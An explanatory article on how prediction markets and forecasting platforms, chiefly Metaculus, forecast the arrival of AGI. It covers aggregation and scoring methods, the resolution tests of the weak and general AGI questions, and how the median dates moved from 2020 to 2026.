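# AGI timeline forecasts on prediction markets and forecasting platforms

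## How are forecasts of AGI made on platforms and markets?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess. Researchers have been guessing when it will arrive for decades. Since about 2020, much of this forecasting has moved to public websites where thousands of people post probabilities and receive scores, to betting markets, and to paid tournaments and panels. Anyone can look up the resulting numbers and later compare them with what happened.

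Two people can agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Each forecasting question therefore has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when and how the site settles it. Metaculus, the largest source of public AGI forecasts, likens these criteria to a legal contract, and gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a question too vague to host. Of its two main AGI questions, the weak AGI question concerns the first "weakly general" system to pass a set of four tests, while the general AI question sets harder tests, including a robotic assembly task. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a median date of 3 September 2027 for the weak AGI question and 8 November 2030 for the general AI question. Because the dates differ by about three years, a "Metaculus AGI date" is hard to interpret without knowing which question it came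 from.

### Platforms, markets and panels

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astronomer Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus, a forecasting platform where anyone can register and submit a probability. The site combines these forecasts. Users earn a public track record, medals and, in some tournaments, cash, but they don't buy or sell anything. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), a study of the site's exchange-rate forecasts, classes Metaculus as a forecasting tournament and warns against confusing it with a prediction market.

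On a prediction market, people trade shares in an outcome. Suppose a share pays $1 if a company announces AGI before 2030 and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 45% expects to gain 15 cents per share, so they buy, which pushes the price up. The price at which buying and selling balance is treated as the crowd's probability, here roughly 30%. A set of contracts with successive deadlines (before 2028, before 2030 and so on) gives a rough curve over dates. Traders who stake more move the price more, whereas a large bankroll gives a forecaster no extra influence on Metaculus. Kalshi and Polymarket run such markets with real money. Contracts with distant deadlines tend to trade at a discount there because they tie up traders' money.

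Manifold runs markets in a play-money currency called mana and lets users write the questions, so the rules can be informal. For example, the creator of *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* promised not to bet and, if the outcome was unclear, to settle the market using their own probability that an AI system could have outperformed the community.

In tournaments and panels, an organiser recruits and pays participants and asks them all the same questions over the same period. Readers therefore know who answered, which is seldom true of a forecasting website. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, has run two relevant projects, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025. Both include domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of AI, alongside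 superforecasters.

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the political scientist Philip Tetlock helped to lead in the early 2010s. The project entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament and grouped each year's most accurate 2% into teams for the following year. Its questions were mostly about near-term geopolitics, so superforecasters have an unusually good record on questions such as whether a government will fall by spring. That record doesn't show that their skill carries over to a technology that may be years or decades away.

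### From one user's curve to a published date

To forecast on the general AI question on Metaculus, a user draws a probability distribution over dates, a curve that is higher where they think AGI is more likely to arrive. One slider moves the peak and others change the shape. Users can combine up to five bell curves and give each a weight, so someone who thinks AGI will come either from current methods within a few years or from a breakthrough decades away can draw two peaks. If the range has an open upper bound, users can also place some probability beyond the last date on the chart, which is the only way to express a belief that AGI will take a century or never come.

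The site then combines the curves. According to Metaculus, it keeps only the latest forecast from each user and numbers these from the oldest, n = 1, to the newest, n = N. Each forecast gets a weight that rises with its number:

w(n) ∝ e^√n

With 400 standing forecasts, the newest has a weight of e^20. Forecast number 361 has a weight of e^19, or 37% as much, and number 324 has 14% as much. The newest 20 forecasts together hold about two-fifths of the total weight. The formula is meant to require roughly √N people to forecast or update before the result shifts substantially, so that a real change of opinion moves the aggregate but one eccentric forecaster has little effect on it.

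Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a "community prediction". On a yes-or-no question, this is the weighted median of their probabilities. On a date question, it is a single curve made from their weighted curves, and the headline date is the curve's median, with half the probability on either side. Until November 2024, Metaculus also maintained a "Metaculus prediction", which gave more weight to users with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, it was only slightly more accurate, with an average squared error (a Brier score, where lower is better) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction.

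The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not on how old they are. If nobody updates for a year, the year-old forecasts keep all their influence. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, point out that Metaculus forecasts tend to arrive in bursts, usually after news. They built an alternative that estimates when the crowd's view changed and gives less weight to earlier forecasts. On 650 Metaculus questions, it beat standard ways of combining forecasts. Metaculus partly addresses the problem by automatically withdrawing a forecast once a tenth of the question's life has passed without an update, unless the user has chosen another setting. On a question due to stay open for thirty years, a forecast can still count for three years without an update.

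A second weakness is that forecasters can copy the crowd. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, so that early answers do not anchor later ones, but afterwards users see the crowd's median and quartiles beside their own. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) includes the judgment of one co-author, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median "with no thought". Metaculus replaced the points system then in use in late 2023, but copying still earns a decent score because the community prediction is more accurate than most of its contributors.

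Forecasts that copy the current community prediction also affect the aggregate. In the Metaculus Journal, an employee of the site recomputed the community prediction on yes-or-no questions with one user removed at a time. More than 90% of individual contributions changed its Brier score by no more than 2%. But some forecasts that repeated the current value had surprisingly large effects, probably because they made the median slower to move later. About 1,900 people have forecast on the general AI question, but they do not represent 1,900 separate opinions.

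### How scoring rewards honesty

When a question resolves, each user receives a score. The obvious rule would be to award the probability that the user gave to whatever happened, so that 80% on a correct "yes" earns 0.8. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show why this fails. Take the question of whether a fair die will land on six, where the true probability is about 17%, and compare the average score for three possible answers. The last column uses the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome:

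S = ln(p)

| Stated chance of a six | Average under the obvious rule | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 |
| 17% | 0.72 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.51 |

Under the obvious rule, the forecaster expects a better score by understating the chance of a six, and the best score by saying 0%. Under the logarithmic score, where higher is better and zero is perfect, the forecaster expects the best score by giving the honest 17%. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probabilities they actually believe. The logarithmic score also penalizes overconfidence heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong.

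For a date question, the score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the date the event occurred. If the chart is scaled so that a flat curve, which treats every date as equally likely, has a height of 1, the flat curve scores ln(1) = 0. A user whose curve has a height of 3 on the actual date scores about 1.1, and a user whose curve has a height of 0.2 there scores about −1.6. Metaculus adds a floor of 0.01 to every curve so that no user can lose infinitely many points. A narrow curve can earn the highest or lowest score depending on when the event occurs, which gives users a reason to draw a curve as wide as their actual uncertainty.

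The site shows users rescaled versions of this score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with the flat curve, or with 50% on a yes-or-no question, and the Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts.

As Hassoun and colleagues note, propriety breaks down when the reward is not proportional to the score, for instance when the whole prize goes to the winner. A contestant then does better to take a long shot and hope to stand out. Metaculus divides tournament prizes according to the square of each entrant's total Peer score, and considers this "essentially proper" if the tournament has enough independent questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported another objection, from the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo, that a proper rule gives a forecaster no guidance on whether to enter a question or how hard to think about it. They were referring to Metaculus's points,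 which a user could gain on many questions even by being as wrong as possible, but for AGI the larger concern is effort.

### Questions that may stay open for decades

A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, which may take a very long time for an AGI question. A forecaster who spends a weekend on the general AI question gets no feedback from it until somebody builds the system or the question closes, whereas forecasting an election or an inflation figure brings feedback within months.

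Metaculus's scoring reduces the reward further. It averages a user's score over the whole scheduled life of a question, and if the event comes early, the remaining time counts as zero. If a forty-year question resolves after ten years, a user who averaged +60 during those ten years ends up with +15. The zeros are there to keep the scoring rule proper. On a question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, only a "yes" can come early, so without the zeros users could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later.

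*Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that rewarding forecasters by profit discourages them from taking on long-term questions, since they could use the same money elsewhere. People who expect AGI to transform the economy, or to end badly, may also reasonably doubt that points or winnings will be much use to them afterwards.

This gives users no reason to lie, because a dishonest forecast earns as little as a careful one. But it means that users forecast largely out of interest and habit, and that they probably put very little thought into some of the published dates.

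Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to avoid the long wait for an outcome by paying forecasters to predict what other skilled people think, which an organiser can observe in a few weeks. The organiser splits the forecasters into groups that cannot confer. Each forecaster gives a probability of AGI by, say, 2050, and also predicts the other group's median answer. The closer that prediction is, the more the forecaster is paid. If the other group's median is 40%, a forecaster who predicted 38% earns more than one who predicted 70%.

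The XPT used reciprocal scoring on its long-range questions so that careful work could be rewarded now instead of in 2050. The argument for the method is that if forecasters can't talk to each other, and each believes the others are capable and trying to get the answer right, the best guide to the others' answers is a careful estimate of the truth.

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for agreeing with another group, so a forecaster who acts on information the other group lacks loses money. If both groups share a mistake, a forecaster who recognizes it and corrects for it does worst. The method can make people try harder, but it cannot show that the group was right.

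### Reading a median and its quartiles

Forecasting sites usually summarise a whole curve with three dates. On 26 October 2026 Metaculus gave these for the general AI question:

| Point on the curve | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 26 March 2028 | 25% |
| Median | 8 November 2030 | 50% |
| Upper quartile | October 2036 | 75% |

The headline "AGI in 2030" comes from the middle row, which gives the median. On this forecast, AGI is as likely to come after November 2030 as before it. The most likely date is the peak of the curve, which usually falls earlier than the median in a lopsided distribution like this one.

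The distribution is lopsided toward later dates. The second quarter of the probability covers about two years and seven months, from March 2028 to November 2030, while the third covers almost six years. The last quarter, the right tail, has no end date and includes the possibility that nothing ever passes the tests. The median contains almost no information about this tail. If every user moved the part of their curve after 2036 a century later, the median would stay on 8 November 2030, because half the probability would still lie on each side. Someone who plans only for 2030 ignores a one-in-four chance of waiting ten years or more from the date of the forecast.

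The quartiles also show how the forecast would change if the median date passed without AGI. Half of the 50% probability that lies beyond November 2030 falls before October 2036. A person who accepted the whole curve, and had learned nothing by November 2030 except that AGI had not arrived, would then give it an even chance of arriving within another six years. The forecast date can therefore move later as time passes without the forecasters having been careless.

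That day, the lower quartile for the weak AGI question was 23 September 2026, a month in the past, although the question was still open. Forecasts that nobody has updated can leave probability on past dates. Forecasters may also put probability there because they believe some system has already met the criteria. Metaculus settles such questions on the date when a system met them, even if the evidence becomes conclusive only later.

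A forecast's long tail may come partly from the tool used to draw it. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,275 Metaculus forecasts that 442 people made on six questions in 2022. Some questions used a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the far end of the range looks compressed. Curves that seemed reasonable on that scale had long right tails on an ordinary one, which the users may not have intended. The tails may still have improved the scores, because most people had underestimated the outbreak and the true figures fell within the tails. McAndrew and colleagues suggest that platforms check whether a curve drawn on a logarithmic scale is the forecast the user meant to make.

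## What do the two main Metaculus questions count as AGI?

Metaculus's two main AGI questions each list four tests, and a single system has to pass all four. The leading models of late 2026 would easily pass most of them. The questions remain open mostly because of the others, which involve playing a video game, assembling a model car and passing long Turing tests that nobody has arranged.

| Question | Test | Pass mark | Status in late 2026 |
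|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Turing test | Good enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
| Weak AGI | Winograd schemas | 90% on a robust version | Almost certainly met |
| Weak AGI | SAT mathematics | 75th percentile, from images of the exam pages | Met |
| Weak AGI | Montezuma's Revenge | All 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Not shown by any general model |
| General AI | Turing test | Two hours, adversarial, with text, images and audio | Not staged |
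| General AI | Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari model or equivalent | Not met |
| General AI | MMLU exam questions | 90% on average across subjects | Met |
| General AI | APPS coding problems | 90% of interview-level problems at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but seldom reported |

### The weak AGI question

Anthony (2020) set the first four tests in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on 18 January 2020, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3, and gave the question a closing date of 1 January 2200. Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) contains the full wording and describes the tests as "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human", though no single program at the time came close to completing all of them.

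In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The Loebner Prize was a Turing test contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a LessWrong post from the GPT-4 period, reconstructs its rules from archived pages. The finals had four judges and four rounds, and in each round every judge questioned a different pair of one bot and one human for 25 minutes. A bot that fooled half the judges would have won the silver medal. The 2018 winner, a chatbot called Mitsuku, took bronze and fell far short of silver. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest. Nobody can win the medal now, so someone has to decide whether a different test is similar enough to count.

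The best-known candidate for a pass is a 2025 experiment in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at once. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a human character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counts this as a pass. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that, by his count in February 2026, only the Atari game remained for the weak AGI question.

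The LessWrong post predates GPT-4.5, but it gives good reasons to doubt that a five-minute chat is enough. Conversations in the Loebner finals lasted five times as long, and the judges were experts who could keep pressing on a weak point. The bot also has to hide some of what it knows. Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, pointed out that a person who instantly gives the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human. Commercial chatbots will also usually refuse to explain how to make a chemical weapon, in language that few people would use. A developer could probably train these habits away, and a model tuned for the purpose in 2026 might well pass the full version. But the test GPT-4.5 passed was much easier than the one the Loebner judges set.

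Winograd schemas test common sense through pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The question suggests WinoGrande as a robust version because its creators filtered out many items answerable from word associations alone. Mollick credits GPT-3 with passing, but it scored only 78% on WinoGrande in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. Developers have mostly stopped reporting this test, so the evidence for newer models is indirect, but it would be very surprising if a leading 2026 model scored below 90%.

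The SAT is an exam that many American students take to apply to university. In 2016, the 75th percentile score in mathematics was 600 out of 800. OpenAI reported a score of 700 for GPT-4 in 2023, and newer models can solve problems far beyond school mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

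The original SAT criterion required the system's training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers rarely describe their training data in that much detail, and data drawn from much of the web probably includes far more than ten. On a strict reading, this limit could have disqualified every leading model, however good it was at math. Metaculus dropped the limit after many people had already forecast on the question, which made the question easier to resolve.

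The remaining test is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game in which the player explores an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding skulls and pits. Points are so rare that a program learning by trial and error can die thousands of times before it scores, which is why AI researchers have long used the game as a hard test of exploration. The system has to learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. At 60 frames a second, that is about 21.6 million frames.

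Specialised programs can explore the whole temple. In 2018 OpenAI described one whose best version found 22 of the 24 rooms, and occasionally all of them, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans*. But it trained for more than a billion frames, and it couldn't hold a conversation or sit an exam.

General models have had the opposite problem. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o played from the screen without practice and scored zero, while a human scored 4,753. It could identify the goal, such as fetching the key, but consistently failed to carry out the moves. This result is a weak guide to late 2026, because GPT-4o was already more than a year old and the Metaculus question allows up to 100 hours of practice.

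More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median human. Unlike Montezuma's Revenge, these games don't require quick reactions. However, an emulator can pause an Atari game between frames, and the phrase "equivalent of" in the 100-hour limit seems to allow this. A current model with an emulator and time to practise could plausibly explore all 24 rooms, but no developer appears to have announced that a model has done so.

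### The general AI question

The general AI question has a stricter standard. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires only that its tests be "completable by at least some humans", so a typical graduate might fail some of them.

Its Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. The judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to unmask the machine. A machine needs to pass only once, provided that Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. Nobody has run such a test with a current model. AGI Society compared Astra with Alan Turing's original proposal, but the only evidence it listed came from earlier GPT models.

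In October 2025, the page for Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) also showed a forecast for when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The median was May 2029, about a year and a half later than the median for the whole weak AGI question at the time. Forecasters therefore seem to expect a fairly relaxed reading of the Loebner requirement. However, only 175 people had answered the question about the long test, compared with about 1,700 for the weak AGI question.

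For the robotics test, the system gets suitable hardware and written instructions and has to assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 Formula One car. A similar demonstration would also count. Assembling the model requires handling small parts, following a long series of steps and noticing mistakes before they affect later ones.

The model car test is the most clearly unmet, though AI control of robots is improving quickly. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which people completed a set of robot tasks with or without help from Anthropic's Claude models. Those with help were about twice as effective, but still took 181 minutes to finish. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed all but one of the tasks in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. It failed to put a ball back in its starting position, which people had also found difficult. Assembling a detailed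 model car is much more delicate, and Clark notes that most robots outside industrial settings are still brittle and generalize poorly.

The third test uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) gave GPT-4o's score as 88.7%, just below the pass mark of 90%. OpenAI had already reported about 92% for its o1 model by then.

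Metaculus has relaxed the rules here too. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the Metaculus question, preserves an older wording that also required the system to score at least 75% in every MMLU subject. By February 2026, the Metaculus page no longer included that requirement. The change matters because some MMLU subjects contain many faulty questions, and a system could score below 75% on one of them without lacking any knowledge.

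APPS, the fourth test, is a collection of programming problems. The older wording requires a score of 90.0% on the interview-level problems. Only the system's first answer to each problem counts ("top-1"), and the program has to pass every test case ("strict accuracy"). In February 2025, Ånestrand cited a score of 22% for GPT-4 and guessed that OpenAI's o3 would exceed 50%, based on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-4 had scored 22.4% and o3 71.7%. APPS and robotics then looked like the two tests furthest from a pass.

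AI has improved much faster at coding than at robotics since then. By July 2026 Clark was reporting that AI systems could complete week-long programming tasks, so interview problems shouldn't be an obstacle. The remaining difficulty is demonstrating this on APPS. Developers seldom report APPS scores, and Ånestrand raised the possibility that the benchmark contains so many errors that even an excellent programmer might not reach 90%.

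### Why neither question has resolved

Metaculus still listed both questions as open on 26 October 2026. The simplest way to settle either question would be a public demonstration of one system passing all four tests. A "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system can pass them would also be enough.

Neither has happened, although some industry leaders have declared that AGI is here. In September 2026, after the release of Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". As AGI Society points out, neither man gave a definition or a test. A statement that would settle the general AI question has to be much more specific and cover the Ferrari assembly task.

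Both questions also require the system to be "unified". It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to report its progress while it plays the game or builds the model. This requirement is meant to rule out a collection of separate programs under one name. Mollick's tally conflicts with this rule because it credits the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. One newer model could presumably do all three, but somebody has to show it. AGI Society makes a similar point about OpenAI's proof on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about fluid flow. An internal model produced the proof and Astra formalised and verified it, so the proof doesn't show what Astra could have found alone.

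People disagree about how much the rule excludes. A developer could train one large model further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would then do everything required, so it would seem unified even if the extra training hadn't improved it at anything else. Others think the rule is a real barrier. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, one trader staked 500 mana on "no" because of the game and the "unified" requirement.

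Companies have little commercial reason to build a system that meets the weak AGI criteria, which include playing a 1984 video game and passing as a person for 25 minutes. *Is weakly general AI already possible*, a LessWrong discussion from the GPT-4 period, includes the argument that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worthwhile. Another participant replied that the Loebner test was harder than this assumed, partly because a judge can start a board game over text and GPT-4 played most board games badly. The first argument has become stronger as models have improved, and forecasts on the weak AGI question now depend largely on whether a company or an enthusiast will stage the tests.

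If a claim about the weak AGI question is contested, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The older wording of the general AI question allows the same kind of committee to resolve it even without a full demonstration or a developer's statement. Committees might disagree about whether five-minute chats are equivalent to the Loebner finals or whether the contest must be re-created. Either way, the resolution date is the day the successful system's capabilities first became public.

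Metaculus can also end a question without an answer. It annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans*, which was about AI systems that make forecasts on the site, when the community's median forecast was August 2032. Its 2021 question about the Loebner silver medal lasted less than five weeks. Forecasters on either AGI question therefore have to consider the administrators' decisions as well as AI progress.

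### Whether a pass would mean AGI

AGI Society notes that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, so anyone who writes a question has to choose substitutes. The most common complaint about Metaculus's choices is that a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most human work. Most of the tests are short, while a typical office job involves projects that run for weeks, with unclear instructions and colleagues who change their minds. Ånestrand warns that a system could meet the criteria without being agentic enough to replace workers, meaning it couldn't pursue a goal through many steps on its own.

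This gap can be wide. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two tests of AI agents. An employer would learn very little about that difference from exam questions such as those in MMLU and the SAT.

Manifold has a market on this complaint, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*. It will resolve when the general AI question does, and its creator will then judge whether the successful system deserves to be called AGI. The rough standard is whether anything more fundamental than scale and resources prevents the system from, say, running a company or developing new medicines. In April 2026 the market gave a 76% chance that the Metaculus question would prove too weak, but very little mana had been traded, so this is the opinion of a handful of people.

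The criteria could also make the general AI question resolve too late. A system that could do every desk job would transform the economy, but the question would stay open if the system couldn't control a robot arm or if its developers had trained it never to pose as a human. For people who care mainly about AI's effect on office work or research, the robotics test adds a largely irrelevant delay. Others count manual skill as part of general intelligence and think the test belongs in the criteria.

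It is also unclear how many forecasters consider these details. Some critics suspect that users enter a date for their own idea of AGI and pay little attention to the listed tests. Defenders reply that experienced Metaculus users are used to checking for differences between a question's wording and its apparent meaning. Readers can't tell from the published curve, because a forecast of 2027 looks the same whether the user applied the listed tests or their own idea of AGI.

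## How have the Metaculus dates moved since 2020?

Both dates are decades earlier than they were in 2020. They swung back and forth in the first two years, moved much earlier in 2022 and early 2023, drifted later during 2025 and moved earlier again in 2026. The latest median for the general AI question, from early December 2026, is 15 April 2030. The latest for the weak AGI question, from October, is 3 September 2027.

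The table compares dated readings of the two questions. Most readings from late 2024 onwards come from archived copies of Metaculus's own pages. Earlier ones come mainly from people who happened to write down the forecast they saw, so they are sparser and usually lack quartiles. A dash marks a missing value.

| Date of reading | Weak AGI median | Weak AGI quartiles | General AI median | General AI quartiles |
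|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | Not yet open | – |
| Late 2020 | 2032 | – | About 2070 | – |
| February 2021 | 2036 | 2029 to 2059 | – | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | – | – |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | – | Mid-2057 | – |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2026 to 2044 | 2045 | 2032 to 2067 |
| July 2022 | March 2029 | – | June 2036 | – |
| September 2022 | – | – | July 2043 | – |
| November to December 2022 | October 2027 | – | 2040 | – |
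| By July 2023 | January 2026 | – | October 2031 | – |
| May 2024 | – | – | 2032 | – |
| December 2024 | Late 2026 | – | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 |
| February 2025 | – | – | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | November 2025 to December 2029 | – | – |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | – | – |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | January 2026 to May 2030 | – | – |
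| 13 October 2025 | August 2027 | March 2026 to March 2031 | October 2033 | – |
| Late October 2025 | September 2027 | April 2026 to May 2031 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| February 2026 | – | – | April 2033 | – |
| March 2026 | – | – | September 2032 | – |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Early December 2026 | – | – | April 2030 | – |

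### Sorting out the early figures

People quote dates from 2027 to 2070 as "the Metaculus AGI forecast" for 2020 to 2022. The dates differ mostly because they come from different Metaculus questions.

Anthony's weak AGI question dates from January 2020, and Matthew Barnett opened the general AI question on 23 August that year, according to Metaculus. A figure from the first half of 2020 must therefore come from the weak question. This fits The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which gives 2050 as the weak question's date in early 2020.

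*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the Metaculus median at about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, without mentioning that there are two questions. The 2033 figure matches the general question. The 2070 figure almost certainly does too, because the weak question stood at about 2032 from August to November 2020. So 2070 was an early reading, from when the general question was at most four months old.

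The low of 2032 and the later peak of 2047 both come from Greg Colbourn's comment on a forum post, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022). Both the post and the comment are about the weak question, but the post refers only to "the first AGI", so these dates are easily mistaken for forecasts on the harder, general question. The post gives a median of 2036 on 12 April 2022, while the general question was still at 2045 eight days later.

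The Decoder's undated article says that "a year ago" the forecast was October 2042 for the weak question and mid-2057 for the general one. Lifeboat reposted the article on 18 July 2023 as *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The weak question had already dropped to 2036 by mid-April 2022, so the older forecasts must come from before then, and the article probably dates from spring 2023. Roser (2023), in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, wrote that the general question's timeline shortened by about a decade in spring 2022. This roughly matches the fall from mid-2057 to 2045, which is about twelve years.

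A third question, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* AGI (Tamay, 2020), asked Metaculus users to predict what the site's best forecasters would say two years later. It resolved as June 2030, which matched neither of the main questions' dates in July 2022. When it closed in late April 2022, about two months before the resolution date, the 81 people who had answered expected May 2035, about five years too late.

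Mixing dates from the two questions can produce a trend that neither question shows. Going from the general question's 2070 to the weak question's January 2026 gives a drop of 44 years, but by mid-2023 the general question's date had moved about 39 years earlier and the weak question's about 24.

### Two years of swings

The median date on the weak question moved from 2050 to 2032 in about half a year. OpenAI released GPT-3 in the middle of that period, which may have contributed to the change. But only about 20 people had forecast on the question at the beginning, so a handful of new forecasters could also have moved the median by years.

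The median then climbed back, from 2036 in February 2021, as recorded in the Astral Codex Ten post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), to 2047 by October. Colbourn wondered whether forecasters were reacting to the absence of a GPT-4. The writer Gwern later saw the same upward drift through 2021 in a graph of the general question, and found it hard to explain because that year's research had mostly supported the idea that larger models would keep getting better.

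These swings are smaller than the spread of the forecasts. In February 2021, the middle half of the weak question's distribution ran from 2029 to 2059, a range that includes both 2036 and 2047, and forecasters gave a 10% chance that the wait would be longer than a century. When a distribution is this wide, a slight change of opinion can shift the median by several years.

The general question's path is harder to reconstruct. If the forecast began near 2070, drifted later through 2021 and still stood at mid-2057 in early 2022, it probably fell steeply in its first few months and then moved partway back. The community seems to have held the 2070 date only briefly.

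### The collapse of 2022 and 2023

In April 2022 the date on the weak question dropped by about a decade in under three weeks. Leong's post of 12 April reported a fall of six years, to 2036. On 18 April, *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) gave the date as 2033 and called the move the sharpest correction in the question's history. *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) recorded a date of November 2032 on the afternoon of 19 April, 14 June 2032 later that afternoon, and 6 February 2032 early the next morning.

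A reply to Gaensbauer (2022) in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* records the Metaculus quartiles for 20 April 2022. Forecasters gave the weak question a 25% chance of resolving by 2026 and the general question a 25% chance of resolving by 2032. The medians were 13 years apart, compared with about three in October 2026.

The weak question's date kept moving earlier, to 9 January 2029 by mid-June and 30 October 2027 by 9 December. The general question was more erratic. Its median was 28 June 2036 on one day in July 2022 and 30 July 2043 in September. Roser found it at 2040 in November, when 315 people had forecast on the question. A comparison of timelines by the research group Epoch AI lists a Metaculus median of 2039, which fits the general question around this time. It also appears to list a 10% chance of AGI by 2025 and a 10% chance that AGI arrives after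 2193. The median had moved much earlier, but forecasters still placed a fair amount of probability on the distant future.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Ten days later, Leong (2023) reported in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that the median date was a little over two years away for the weak AGI question and about ten years away for the general question. By July at the latest, the medians were January 2026 for the weak question and October 2031 for the general one.

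Gabe M, a commenter on Leong's post, fitted a straight line to the general question's whole history. The median had been moving earlier by about 5.5 years per calendar year, and if that trend continued, the predicted date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts since the start of 2022 gave a rate of 16 years per year and a date of 31 October 2023. Another commenter objected that the result depended on the choice of line, and that the data could equally show one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a noisy plateau.

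That objection held up well, as the dates stopped getting earlier soon afterwards. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives a median of 2032 for the general question in May 2024, and in December Metaculus showed 1 January 2032, slightly later than in mid-2023. The weak question moved from January 2026 to late 2026 over the same period.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The median on Metaculus's general question fell sharply once more before the drift began. Between December 2024 and February 2025, it moved 21 months earlier, to 4 April 2030. OpenAI announced its o3 model in late December, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January. Both models work through a problem at length before answering, and both did unusually well on hard mathematics and coding tests.

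By 13 October 2025 the date had slipped to October 2033, three and a half years later than the February forecast. The median for Anthony's weak AGI question moved from 7 February 2027 in June to 17 October 2027 by the end of October.

Some of this drift would have happened even if forecasters hadn't changed their minds. Suppose the general question's February curve had put 10% of its probability before October 2025. Once October arrived without AGI, a forecaster who still accepted the rest of the curve would have moved their median to the old 55th percentile, perhaps a year later than before. The actual move was more than three times as large, so forecasters must also have become more pessimistic about the pace of progress or about the robotics test.

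On the weak question, the effect of passing time is easier to see in the lower quartile, which moved from 20 November 2025 in the June reading to 28 December in July, 10 January 2026 in September and 12 March in mid-October. At each reading, forecasters gave roughly a one-in-four chance that a system would pass within the next four to six months.

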